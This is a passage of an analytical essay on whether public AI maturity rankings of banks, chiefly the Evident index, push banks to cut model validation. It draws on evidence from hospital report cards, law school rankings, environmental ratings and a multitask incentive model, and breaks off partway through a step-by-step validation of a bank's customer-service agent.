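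The average fell in 2025 partly because the researchers replaced the indicators, made several harder to satisfy, and added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. Some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for training. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, but also notes the change in criteria. The averages alone don't show how much of the fall came from companies disclosing less.

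Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. Five of the largest developers, including Google and OpenAI, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a very high one. If banks behave the same way, rankings will put the most pressure on those near the bottom.

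The index does show that outsiders can score companies on what they disclose about their tests. Its criteria include whether a developer evaluated a model's risks before release and whether others could reproduce the evaluation. Most companies publish evaluations of their main models, but many give too little detail for anyone to repeat them.

### How someone might rank validation

A ranking of validation would need indicators of what validators do. The three below are illustrations with invented numbers, and no publisher uses them.

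A firm can be scored on the share of its live AI systems that were validated before first use. If a bank has 200 AI systems in use and independent validators reviewed 150 of them before launch, its score is 75%. If managers then reclassify 40 of the other 50 as ordinary software, the score rises to 150 out of 160, or 94%, without any more testing. Managers could also raise the score by calling a launch a pilot, even if thousands of customers use it, or by passing systems after a very brief review.

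The indicator therefore depends on a complete inventory, and it is unclear how many banks have one. Deloitte reports that 72% of banks keep less than half of their AI use cases in a central register. But it also reports that systemically important banks register 68% of their use cases on average, and other banks 73%. These figures cannot all be right, because if 72% of banks had registered less than half, the average across all banks could not exceed 64%.

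Suppose a ranking used the average time since last validation, and a bank's validators last reviewed each of its ten systems 24 months ago. If they quickly repeat the reviews of the five simplest, the average falls to 12 months, while the five most important systems are as overdue as before. The ranking's publisher could give material systems more weight, but it would have to rely on the bank's own judgement of which ones are material. Even a month-old validation may be out of date if the vendor has since replaced the underlying model. It would help to restart the count only when validators have tested the new version.

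**Deployments restricted or withdrawn after review.** Bank A restricts or withdraws 10 of the 40 systems its validators review, and Bank B only 1 of 40. Bank A's validators may have real authority, which the FDIC suggests judging by whether their work leads to changes. Or Bank B's developers may be better and fix faults before the formal review. If the publisher treats a high number as good, a bank can submit weak proposals that it expects to reject, or attach trivial restrictions to sound systems. If the publisher treats a low number as good, managers have a reason to press validators to approve everything, and the ranking would weaken effective challenge.

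Using the three indicators together would make some of these tricks harder. A bank that approved everything after a brief review would do well on the first two but would have almost no restrictions to report. An outsider would then have reason to ask for examples of what the validators had found.

Banks have good reasons to keep such figures private. A list of withdrawn systems could help a customer sue over a bad decision, or show a fraudster where controls failed. Journalists might report 10 restricted systems as 10 failures, even if the validators had caught every fault before it did harm. The first bank to publish would also look worse than competitors that disclosed nothing, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

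A publisher working from public information cannot solve this, but a supervisor can require banks to report the figures, set common definitions and check the figures against each bank's records. It could then show each bank where it stands among unnamed peers. This would give managers a useful comparison without creating another public rank for them to defend.

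## How ranked banks respond

Banks that rank well advertise it, so a high rank is worth something to them. But the second step of the claim requires banks to change their conduct to raise their scores, and the advertising doesn't show that they do. A bank could run its AI programme as it would have anyway and issue a press release when it ranks well.

### Advertising a rank

JPMorganChase's *Annual Report 2025* lists first place on the Evident index among the bank's number-one positions, alongside its share of US retail deposits and its credit card sales. In a company blog post, JPMorganChase (2025) quoted its chief data and analytics officer, Teresa Heitsenrether, praising Evident's "independent analysis". Evident (2024) printed a testimonial from her on its index page. JPMorganChase and Evident therefore each have an interest in the other's reputation.

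In 2025, Dave McKay, the chief executive of Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), called the bank's rank "proof" of its long investment in AI, and he used the same word in 2026. According to the 2026 press release, RBC used machine learning to raise credit limits for about 40% more newcomers to Canada than conventional methods would have allowed, which came to nearly $300 million in extra credit. A model that helps decide who can borrow is probably material. RBC's validators may have tested it thoroughly, but the release doesn't cover the testing, and including it would do little to improve the bank's rank.

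Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank) presents its rank as evidence of good governance. CommBank's *2024 Sustainability Reporting* (2024) lists a joint first place for leadership in responsible AI under governance. The next year, the bank rose from fifth to fourth overall, which CommBank (2025) attributed to its sustained investment in responsible AI. CommBank (2026) told business customers that the ranking recognises the governance needed to scale AI responsibly. Evident gives responsible AI only a tenth of the total score and mostly measures what banks publish about it.

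A ranking could affect validation even at a bank that never tries to improve its rank, because directors who take a high rank as a sign that controls are sound may ask fewer questions about them. Nobody has shown that any board has reasoned this way, and it would be hard to observe from outside.

Almost all the publicity also comes from banks that did well in the rankings. A bank that drops ten places has no reason to announce it, so press releases show little about how managers react to a fall, when ranking pressure is probably strongest.

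### What the climbing banks changed

Lloyds Banking Group rose from 27th to 15th in 2025. *JPMorgan Chase out in front* (Jones, 2025) reports that Lloyds gained 12 places in Talent, 20 in Leadership and 14 in Transparency, and was one of four banks to improve in all four pillars. Alexandra Mousavizadeh of Evident credited a new central AI team, more AI hiring, and fuller disclosure of the bank's active use cases and long-term plans.

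The table separates what Lloyds and five other banks communicated from whom they hired and what they launched. It draws on accounts of the 2025 edition by Mousavizadeh and Ayles, by Finextra, and by Jones. A dash means those accounts give no example.

| Bank | Places gained | Communication | Hiring | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groupe BPCE | 15 | – | – | Generative AI portal for 40,000 employees |
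| Charles Schwab | 14 | Announced more than 90 use cases in development | – | – |
| Lloyds | 12 | More detail on use cases and plans | Central AI team, more AI specialists | Athena, an internal search assistant |
| Morgan Stanley | 5 | Published the time saved by a coding tool | More AI specialists | Several generative AI tools |
| Goldman Sachs | 2 | Published results of several use cases | Largest rise in AI staff as a share of employees | AI assistant for the whole firm |
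| JPMorganChase | 0 (already first) | Detailed account of use cases and their value | Largest AI workforce of the 50 banks | LLM Suite for more than 200,000 people |

Most of these banks did all three things at once, so the overall rank cannot show which one mattered. For Lloyds, the weights allow a rough estimate. Jones reports that its score rose by more than 20%. Lloyds ranked near the middle in 2024, when the average score was 32.8. If it had about 30 points then, a 20% rise would be six points. To gain six points, a bank would need about 13 more points in Talent alone, 40 more in Leadership alone, or 24 more in each of Leadership and Transparency. Lloyds could therefore have gained that much through communication alone only by transforming its disclosures, and it probably needed the hiring as well.

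The disclosure still reflected real systems. Lloyds introduced Athena in July 2025, and six months later 20,000 employees were using it to look up answers to customers' questions, according to Financial IT's *Lloyds Banking Group Expects Over £100 Million in Value from Next-Generation AI* (2026). Lloyds said Athena cut search time by 66% on average. It did not publish an error rate, which matters because an employee may pass a wrong answer on to a customer. The quick rollout alone doesn't show that the bank cut its testing short, since validators may have finished before July.

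JPMorganChase's biggest gain in 2025 was in Leadership, where it became the first bank to get a perfect score. Banking Exchange's *JPMorganChase Named Leading Bank for AI Innovation* attributes this to the bank's ability to catalogue its use cases, assess their financial impact and describe their deployment in detail. If other banks did the same to raise their scores, their validators might get a more complete inventory. However, a list drawn up for investors would probably favour successes, while validators also need to know about the small tools and failed pilots that nobody wants to publicise.

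Morgan Stanley's gain shows that a bank can sometimes earn credit by publishing results from a tool it has already built, without taking resources from validation. The bank disclosed that DevGen.AI, its tool for rewriting old software, had reviewed more than nine million lines of code and saved 280,000 hours. Finextra reports that publishing such results raised the bank's Transparency score. Evident counts use-case results under Leadership, so Finextra may have named the wrong pillar, although Morgan Stanley rose in both.

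Capital One is an important exception. In 2025 it halved the gap to JPMorganChase, according to Banking Exchange, while ranking only 20th in Leadership and 17th in Transparency. Its easiest way to challenge for first place would have been to disclose more about systems it already had. Instead it fell to 40th in Leadership in 2026, and JPMorganChase widened its lead again, as Euronews reports. Ranking pressure was evidently too weak to change Capital One's disclosures, either because the bank cares little about coming first or because it values secrecy more.

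### Talk, hiring and deployment across the 50 banks

Banks began to talk about AI much more after the index appeared. In its Leadership Report, Evident (2024) counted more than 1,250 references to AI in the 50 banks' annual reports, press releases and LinkedIn posts over a year, up 59% on the year before. UK banks nearly tripled theirs. Evident also found that 15 banks, up from six, told investors that AI was a strategic priority and described specific use cases in production with their returns. The number of banks giving substantive information therefore grew faster than the number of references to AI, but 35 of the 50 still did not meet this standard.

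The increase continued the following year, when the number of banks that published a total for their active use cases rose from 12 to 25 and the number that disclosed the effect of at least one use case rose from 26 to 32, according to Jones.

Evident openly encourages this. In a heading in its 2024 Leadership Report, it warned that chief executives "remain silent on AI at their own risk". At the time, only 17 of the 50 discussed AI-specific topics in public. A communications director could use that finding to persuade the chief executive to give an interview, which would then count towards the bank's Leadership score. This is probably the most direct way the ranking influences a bank's behaviour, and it has little to do with how the bank tests its models.

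The 50 banks' AI headcount rose by more than 25% in 2025, while the number of people working on responsible AI more than doubled, Mousavizadeh and Ayles report. A bank that was diverting resources from controls to development would be unlikely to expand its responsible AI staff faster than its AI staff as a whole. But responsible AI staff include researchers and people who write policies, and the group started from a much smaller number. Evident did not report how many of them test systems before launch, or whether the growth kept up with the number of systems awaiting review.

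Headcount can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI strategy or a desire to improve the Talent score. Capital One's AI team grew by 73% in 2025, largely because the bank bought Discover, a credit card company.

Deployment is the response that matters most for validation, but it has the weakest evidence. The banks in the table launched large systems, but none of the public accounts shows that the index led a bank to launch one, or to launch one earlier. The Mousavizadeh and Ayles account of Charles Schwab covers use cases in development, which the bank could disclose without deploying any of them.

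### Is a rank ever a target?

A published target would be much better evidence of ranking pressure than a press release. For example, a bank might promise investors a place in the top ten by a certain year, tie part of an executive's bonus to its rank, or advertise for a manager to improve that rank. No known annual report, pay scorecard or job advertisement shows a bank doing any of these. JPMorganChase reports its rank as an achievement rather than a target.

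The targets banks do publish are financial. RBC aims for $700 million to $1 billion of value from AI by 2027. Financial IT reports that Lloyds put the value of generative AI at about £50 million in 2025 and expects more than £100 million in additional value in 2026. Lloyds mentions its 12-place rise near the end of the same announcement, as outside recognition. In 2026, CommBank's *Financial highlights* included a reputation score and a staff engagement measure among the non-financial results, but no AI ranking.

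This counts against the strong claim that executives run their banks to score well on the index. It is less informative about whether some managers, such as a head of AI, watch their bank's rank closely, since they could do that without anyone's bonus terms mentioning Evident. Fifty banks publish thousands of pages a year, so a wider search might find an example, and most managers' objectives are private. Evident also sells help with preparing for its next update, and presumably has customers for it.

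### Investors, costs, rivals and vendors

Even without a ranking, large banks would have strong reasons to launch AI quickly, and investors are one of them. When CommBank presented its annual results in August 2025, financial analysts wanted to know what it was getting for its AI spending, according to iTnews' *CBA's leaders are keeping a close watch on AI metrics*. Chief executive Matt Comyn told them that speed of execution would matter a great deal in the long term. He also expected the larger efficiencies to take years, partly because of the accuracy and quality required.

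CommBank hired 2,000 engineers that year. The bank said it wanted to modernise its technology faster and depend less on outside suppliers, though someone who saw only the index might think it was trying to improve in Talent. It also reported 35% more technology changes and 30% fewer critical incidents. Those figures come from the bank and cover technology in general, but they suggest that faster change does not always make systems less reliable.

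Cost is another source of pressure. Lloyds plans to save £2 billion by 2030, with much of the saving coming from AI, according to The Next Web's *Lloyds Bank bets on AI to cut £2bn in costs by 2030*. The bank wants to reduce costs from about 50% of income to below 45%. If a delay in validation holds up a system that would save £20 million a year, each month of delay costs the bank about £1.7 million. Managers can put that figure in a budget more easily than they can estimate what a place in the Evident index is worth.

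Ranked banks also face pressure from rivals. *UK's biggest financial groups are racing to deploy AI* (Recamara, 2026) presents the £13 billion Lloyds plan as part of a wider shift at UK banks and insurers from AI pilot projects to AI as core strategy. Newer firms are competing too. In a KPMG survey of US executives, 58% of the banking respondents agreed that companies built around AI were beginning to take customers and market share in banking.

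Companies that supply AI models and software can also influence the timetable. A bank that has announced a partnership with a supplier, or owns part of it, has a reason to show that it uses the supplier's products. CommBank has partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and opened a Seattle office to work more closely with technology suppliers. BNP Paribas invested in the French AI company Mistral in 2024 and later gave 50,000 investment banking employees a platform with access to Mistral's models.

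In the same KPMG survey, 81% of banking respondents named implementation speed as important when a bank considers deploying AI agents, and 78% named reliability (KPMG, 2026). Significant cost reduction and easy integration with existing systems each got 76%.

KPMG's survey does not show that bankers put speed ahead of reliability. It covered 130 executives across industries, all at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, but KPMG did not publish the number from banks. If there were 30, the gap between 81% and 78% would amount to one person, and the margin of error on each figure would be about 14 percentage points. Respondents could also choose both speed and reliability. KPMG did not ask which they would give up if a reliable agent took six months longer, and that choice is the one that would affect validation. It also did not ask about rankings.

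Other answers suggest that bankers take the difficulty of agents seriously. The complexity of agentic systems was their most common barrier to deployment, at 68%, and 52% said their boards discuss every quarter whether AI outputs can be trusted to be accurate and fair. But 84% would keep investing whether or not they could measure an immediate return, 25 percentage points more than in the survey as a whole. These executives clearly feel pressure to continue, but the survey doesn't identify its source.

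### Why the pressures are hard to separate

Suppose a bank hires 200 AI engineers, launches a customer assistant and publishes the hours it saves. It might do this to please investors, cut costs, catch up with a competitor, use a model it has licensed from a vendor, or rise in the Evident index. The same actions would serve the last aim too, because Evident set out to measure what a bank serious about AI would do. An observer therefore can't tell from the bank's actions which of the five explanations is right.

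These pressures also reinforce one another. According to Jones, Mousavizadeh argued in 2025 that banks that fall behind on AI risk losing the confidence of boards, regulators and investors. If investors read the index, a poor rank can weaken their confidence, and a manager who responds to their concerns is responding indirectly to the ranking. He also told an audience that banks that are behind "need to up their game quickly", according to Finextra. Evident has a commercial interest in that message, but many bank executives would agree with it without having seen the index.

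Changes in Evident's method offer one way to separate the ranking's effect from other causes. After Evident began tracking use-case announcements in 2024, the number of banks that published a total for their use cases doubled within a year. The timing is consistent with a response to the ranking, but also with growing curiosity among investors, who had by then been hearing about generative AI for two years. A researcher could compare the 50 ranked banks with similar unranked ones. If disclosure jumped only among the ranked banks, and mainly on the items Evident had begun to count, the ranking would be the likelier cause. Testing whether the ranking affects validation would require the same comparison using data on review times and rejected systems, which banks keep private.

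For now, the second step is most plausible for communication, because disclosure takes little effort, Evident tells banks what it counts, and banks have disclosed more of it. In hiring, the ranking may reinforce decisions that banks had other good reasons to make. There is no public evidence that it has changed a decision about deployment. Someone who gave the second step a 70% chance should therefore give a much lower chance to the version the claim depends on, in which banks change something that competes with validation.

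### False claims about AI

A bank could also try to climb the rankings by exaggerating its use of AI, but securities law makes that risky. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers over false claims about AI. Delphia, based in Toronto, had claimed to use machine learning on its clients' data to help choose investments, but it could not do this. It agreed to pay $225,000. Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and agreed to pay $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

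Both firms were much smaller than the banks in the index, and penalties of that size would not trouble a large bank. Embarrassment and the prospect of shareholder lawsuits are probably the larger deterrent. A bank that reports 90 use cases should therefore be able to list them if the SEC asks. These risks make public announcements somewhat more trustworthy as evidence, though a bank can still make a weak system sound impressive without writing anything false.

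The same law does little to stop banks from deploying AI too quickly. If a bank launches an agent after a week of testing and announces only the launch, the announcement is true. The bank would face this kind of case if it also claimed to have tested the agent rigorously, so a cautious lawyer might delete that claim. Enforcement may even make the problem slightly worse at a bank determined to climb the rankings, because if it can't safely announce a system that doesn't exist, it has more reason to put a real one into service.

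## What public rankings did to hospitals, law schools and polluters

Nobody has measured whether AI maturity rankings change how banks test their models, but researchers have studied how other public rankings affected surgeons, law schools and factories. Their findings bear on the claim's second step, that firms change their conduct to raise a score, and on its third, that this change takes something away from work the score doesn't measure.

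### Surgeons chose healthier patients

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons that November. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that hospitals would not look bad just for taking difficult cases. But a surgeon who examines a patient learns things that no state database records, and could improve a score by turning away people who were sicker than the data showed.

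Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients who each have a 2% risk of dying and 10 who each have a 20% risk, and the state's risk adjustment doesn't distinguish between the two groups. The surgeon's expected death rate is 3.8%. If the surgeon declines the 10 high-risk patients, it falls to 2% without any improvement in skill.

To find out whether this happened, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in the other states between 1987 and 1994. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups of states would have followed parallel trends without the report cards, so any extra change in New York and Pennsylvania is the report cards' effect. The data came from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, and covered about 1.8 million heart attack patients and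 970,000 bypass patients. Because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack, outcomes for all heart attack patients include the people surgeons declined to operate on.

The researchers judged how ill patients were by how much hospital care they had needed the year before. After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were about 4 to 5% less ill, relative to the trend elsewhere. Heart attack patients showed no such change. A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, but all the extra operations went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery with a balloon.

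The healthier patients gained little from the extra surgery, and the sicker ones did much worse. The sicker patients' rate of readmission with heart failure rose about 2.3 percentage points more than the healthier patients' rate. The average rate was 9.4%. Their death rate rose 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but showed no reliable change in another. Hospital spending per patient rose about 4%, although this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared the two states only with their neighbours. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

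Earlier studies had reported dramatic improvements in care because they looked only at people who had the operation. When Dranove and colleagues did the same, they also found that the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point, which they attribute to the change in who received surgery. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people treat it as a target. A low death rate became a less reliable sign of a good surgeon once surgeons had a reason to lower it by declining patients.

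In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients. Other surveys found that the report cards had little effect on anyone's decisions.

The report cards did some good too, by improving how heart attack patients were matched to hospitals. Teaching hospitals in the two states treated more of the severely ill, who probably belonged there, since the researchers treat teaching status as a rough sign of quality.

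The design of a report card may also matter. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness instead of by operation, so a hospital could not remove a patient from its figures by refusing to operate. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence of patient selection there, and heart failure rates among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to other states. They doubted that these less detailed report cards had much influence, so the fall may be a coincidence. Still, they suggested that future report cards should cover everyone with a given illness. Applying this to a ranking of validation would require a complete inventory of each bank's AI systems.

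The study covers at most the first four years, and the researchers warn that the long-run effects could be positive if weak surgeons leave the field and others invest in their skills. Some evidence suggests that publicity drives both the good and the bad responses. According to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a later study by Chen and Meinecke also found that patient selection and quality improvement occur when report cards are public. If that holds for banks, a supervisor who privately showed each bank its rank among its peers would see less gaming but also less effort to improve.

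### Law schools worked on the parts of their rank they could control

The ranking most like Evident's is the one U.S. News & World Report publishes for American law schools. It is also a weighted composite, based on schools' reputations, students' test scores and grades, and graduates' jobs.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied its effects in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). Reactivity is their word for people changing their behaviour because someone is measuring them. They relied mainly on interviews with people at law schools. Without a comparison group, they could not measure the size of an effect, as is possible with the Medicare data. But administrators could explain what they had done and why, which is the kind of evidence that is missing for banks.

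Law schools worked out which components of their rank they could influence and tried to improve those. Many set targets for the incoming class's test scores and grades, and used scholarships to attract applicants who would raise both. Some moved applicants with low test scores into part-time programmes, because U.S. News did not then count part-time students' scores. If a school with 200 full-time students moves the 20 with the lowest scores, its median shifts up ten places in the original list, though the school teaches the same people.

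*Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) summarises how law schools came to accept a ranking they had at first condemned. Applicants and employers found it useful for comparing schools, so a school that ignored it risked losing them. Schools then took up activities that would raise their rank, even when the benefit to students was less clear.

U.S. News and the American Bar Association tightened the rules for reporting graduates' jobs, so that work in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as work in a law firm. But Sauder described "a continual game" in an interview, saying that people find a way around each improvement (GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016)).

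The law schools are strong evidence for the second step, because they changed admissions and spending as well as publicity. They are weaker evidence for the third, because a dean who spends more on scholarships must spend less on something else, but the interviews don't establish that teaching got worse. Law schools supplied much of the data themselves, while Evident gathers public information, so banks have fewer figures to manipulate. But the schools had to work out for themselves how to improve their rank, while Evident's members can pay for a diagnosis.

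### Polluters cleaned up

In the early 2000s KLD Research & Analytics, a US firm that rated companies for socially responsible investors, extended its ratings to several thousand more companies. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used this expansion to compare newly rated companies with similar unrated ones, in a sample of several hundred. They expected poorly rated companies to respond most, especially where improvement was cheap or would bring larger benefits. Companies with a poor environmental rating later cut their toxic emissions more than unrated companies or those with better ratings.

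In a follow-up study of 252 companies between 2000 and 2004, Sharkey and Bromley compared each company's emissions with its own in other years. They confirmed that poorly rated companies cut emissions more than unrated ones, but found that companies with good, mixed or neutral ratings did too. Rated companies also cut their emissions further as KLD rated more of their competitors, while unrated companies on average did not respond.

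The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. Taken literally, Sharkey and Bromley's basic model implies that a poor rating cut a company's emissions by more than 80%, and that emissions across the sample fell by more than half every year regardless of ratings. Because the model uses the logarithm of emissions, a few companies that went from emitting a little to emitting nothing can produce enormous percentage changes.

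The improvements seem to have been real. Companies report their own emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency, so they could have reported lower figures without cutting emissions, but Sharkey and Bromley found evidence against misreporting. Many of the available measures were also simple, and some of these save money. One electrical equipment maker reduced its copper emissions by cutting wire more accurately, and a chemicals firm had shift supervisors look for leaks every four hours.

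This is the best case for public ratings, because the rating drew attention to a real problem that companies could fix fairly cheaply. But neither study examined whether the companies neglected something KLD did not rate, such as maintenance unrelated to emissions. The evidence on polluters therefore supports the second step, in a form that benefited the public, but does not test the third.

An earlier KLD rating had the opposite effect. In the early 1990s KLD labelled companies generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pretax profits to charity, and one of KLD's founders hoped the others would give more. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) that the companies without the label didn't respond, and those with it cut their giving by about a quarter, from more than 2% of profits to about 1.5%.

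Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers wanted to avoid the label, because shareholders at the time might have thought generosity wasteful and because praise attracts scrutiny. The new average is close to KLD's threshold, so some managers may instead have learned how little they needed to give to meet it. Either way, a rating's effect depends on whether the people a company answers to care about what the rating measures. Bank investors mostly want to hear about AI, so a high AI rank is unlikely to embarrass a bank the way a reputation for generosity apparently embarrassed these companies.

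### What happens to the work that nobody scores

Nursing homes provide the most direct evidence on the third step, because researchers could observe both what the public score covered and what it left out. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) studied a US programme that required nursing homes to disclose certain quality measures. Quality improved on the reported measures and deteriorated on the unreported ones.

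Lu found no evidence that the homes had reduced the staff and other resources that support quality. The most likely explanation is that they redirected effort within the same resources. A bank could do the same by keeping all its validators but asking them to spend more time helping developers, and Evident's headcount would not show the change.

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues, reports a similar result from a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories. When the workers received a bonus for each extra unit they produced, output rose and quality fell. A bonus paid to an individual is a much stronger incentive than a place in a league table, so the experiment is better evidence of how people divide their effort than of how strongly a bank would respond to a ranking.

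Lu (2023) told a US Senate committee that disclosure motivates nursing homes to improve their care. But she also said that providers may respond to report cards by "cherry picking" their patients or by "teaching to the test", which means concentrating on the qualities the public can see. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of nursing home ratings, describes false self-reporting as a strong possibility but has no direct evidence of it.

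Inspections also produce mixed responses. Chen and Dillender found in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* that nursing homes responded to a central quality inspection by using more and better staff, which presumably helped residents. But the homes also admitted fewer people and temporarily discharged more, which made them easier to run during the inspection. Replacing a ranking with inspection would therefore not remove the incentive to look good for the assessor.

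### A model of two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, gave economists their standard explanation for results like Lu's. They sought to explain, among other things, why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives. Most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for the one that is easy to measure draws effort away from the others. An employer who cares about all of them may therefore do better to pay no bonus.

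A simplified version of the idea applies to a bank that chooses an amount of visible deployment, *a*, and an amount of validation, *b*. It gains *p* for each unit of deployment and *q* for each unit of validation. It chooses *a* and *b* to maximise:

pa + qb − ½(a² + b²) − gab

The first two terms are the rewards. The third is the cost of the work, which rises faster the more of either task the bank does. In the last term, *g* describes how each task affects the cost of the other. If *g* is positive, more deployment makes each unit of validation more expensive, for instance because both need the same engineers, and if *g* is negative, more deployment makes validation cheaper.

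At the best choice, one more unit of either task costs exactly as much as it earns:

p = a + gb

q = b + ga

Rearranging the first equation gives a = p − gb. Putting that into the second gives q = b + gp − g²b, and therefore:

b = (q − gp) ÷ (1 − g²)

The same steps give a = (p − gq) ÷ (1 − g²). Both formulas hold if *g* lies between −1 and 1 and neither result is negative.

The table keeps the reward for validation at q = 1 and raises the reward for deployment from 1 to 1.5. The numbers are illustrative.

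| How the tasks interact | p | Deployment (a) | Validation (b) | Validation per unit of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Neither affects the other (g = 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neither affects the other (g = 0) | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| They support each other (g = −0.5) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
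| They support each other (g = −0.5) | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 0.88 |

When the tasks compete, the higher reward for deployment halves validation, even though the reward for validation has not changed. At p = 2 the bank would stop validating. When the tasks support each other, the same change raises validation from 2 to 2.33. Whether ranking pressure raises or lowers the total amount of validation therefore depends on the sign of *g*, which public data do not show.

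In the last column, however, validation per unit of deployment falls in all three cases of this example because deployment grows faster. It falls by an eighth even when the tasks support each other. A bank could truthfully report that it was spending more on validation than ever while each new system received less of it. For customers, the scrutiny of the system they are dealing with matters more than the total.

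The size of the change in *p* also matters, and launches have little weight in the Evident score. If the ranking raised *p* by 5%, from 1 to 1.05, validation would fall from 0.67 to 0.63 when the tasks compete. That loss would be real but very hard to detect from outside.

A supervisor can offset the pressure by raising *q*, for example by penalising banks that launch untested systems. With g = 0.5 and p = 1.5, increasing *q* from 1 to 1.25 brings validation back to 0.67. Deployment would then be 1.17, above its original 0.67, so the bank would keep most of its expansion. The fourth step of the claim is, in effect, that supervisors do not raise *q* enough.

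In a real bank, *g* probably varies with the time available. Over a few months the number of specialists who understand agents is roughly fixed, and a validator who helps finish a launch can't review another system that week. Over several years the bank can hire and train more people. It can also build test tools and activity logs that developers and validators both use, and *g* may then turn negative. The risk to validation should therefore be greatest when a bank speeds up suddenly, and smaller when it expands at a pace its control staff can match.

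### How far the comparisons carry over

These cases make it quite likely that organisations in general respond to public scores. They are less useful for predicting how a bank will respond to the Evident index, partly because the scores measured different things. A surgical death rate and a factory's emissions are close to what the public cares about, so the easiest way to improve them is sometimes to do better work. The Evident index mostly counts staff, research and public statements. In this respect banks resemble law schools more than polluters, and should be more tempted to improve the indicators than what those indicators are meant to measure.

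Regulation may also work differently for banks than it did for polluters. Sharkey and Bromley found that poorly rated companies responded to the rating of their peers only in heavily regulated industries, where even unrated companies cut their emissions. Official scrutiny and public ratings seem to have reinforced each other in their industry comparison. Banks are heavily regulated too, but their supervisors want models to be tested, while the ranking mainly rewards having people who build them. With pollution, the regulator and the rating agency wanted the same thing.

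The rankings differed most in who used them. Law school applicants and their future employers used the U.S. News ranking to compare schools, so a school with a lower rank could lose good students. The evidence on whether patients use rankings is more mixed. Dranove and colleagues cite survey evidence that report cards had little effect on decisions, but also a study in which highly rated surgeons and hospitals in New York gained market share. In Lu's study, demand for nursing homes began to respond to changes in the published scores.

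Few bank customers are known to choose a bank by its AI rank, and most have probably never heard of the index, so a bank that drops ten places is unlikely to lose deposits because of it. The ranking could still do harm if investors, prospective engineers or the bank's own directors take notice of it. Companies responded to KLD's environmental ratings even though the main audience was investors. But investors may have seen a poor environmental rating as a sign of clean-up costs or lawsuits, whereas they can learn from a low AI rank only that the bank may be falling behind, which they can also judge from its costs and profits. Ranking pressure on banks is therefore probably weaker than it was on law schools, and any harm to validation is probably smaller as a result.

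## Validating a bank's customer-service agent, step by step

A bank under pressure to launch can cut validation at many points, and an example shows what it would lose at each. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service agent on a vendor's language model. The agent chats with customers, blocks payment cards and refunds fees, and the bank expects it to handle 100,000 conversations in its first year. Researchers tested several similar agents in 2026, and their results suggest where this one might go wrong.

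### Purpose and limits

Validators need a claim that a test could prove wrong. Hsu and colleagues propose one with four parts: how much the agent does without a person's approval, where it works, what it may and may not do, and the controls that contain it. The bank might state that its agent serves retail customers in the mobile app once they have passed an identity check. The agent may block the customer's own card on request and refund fees of up to €50 per conversation. It passes larger refunds to a supervisor, and it may not unblock a card, offer credit or reveal anything about another person's account.

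The bank should also set its pass marks before testing, because a team that has seen the results can choose marks the agent has already met. It might accept a wrong action in at most 1% of conversations, and no disclosure of another customer's data in any test. Hsu and colleagues would withhold approval from an agent that fails such a safety minimum, even if its average score is high.

### A design the bank can only partly see

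The validators next ask whether the design suits the task, but the vendor won't show them its training data or code. Banks have had this problem with purchased models for years. In a survey by ProSight (2026), an association of financial risk professionals, only 2% of respondents said vendors explained the hidden parts of their models very well. Yet 96% had not ended any vendor relationship over such failings in three years. According to RMA (2024), about 65% of banks compensate by comparing the product with other models, reading published research, monitoring it more closely or restricting its use.

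The bank can inspect the software it built around the model, which engineers call the harness. The harness controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and whether anything checks its actions. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) measured how much the harness matters in a simulated retail bank, where the agent could take actions such as refunding fees and blocking cards. Four models each worked through the same 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 conversations. One harness gave the model the bank's whole manual, another made it search for the relevant section, and a third had a second copy of the model review every action.

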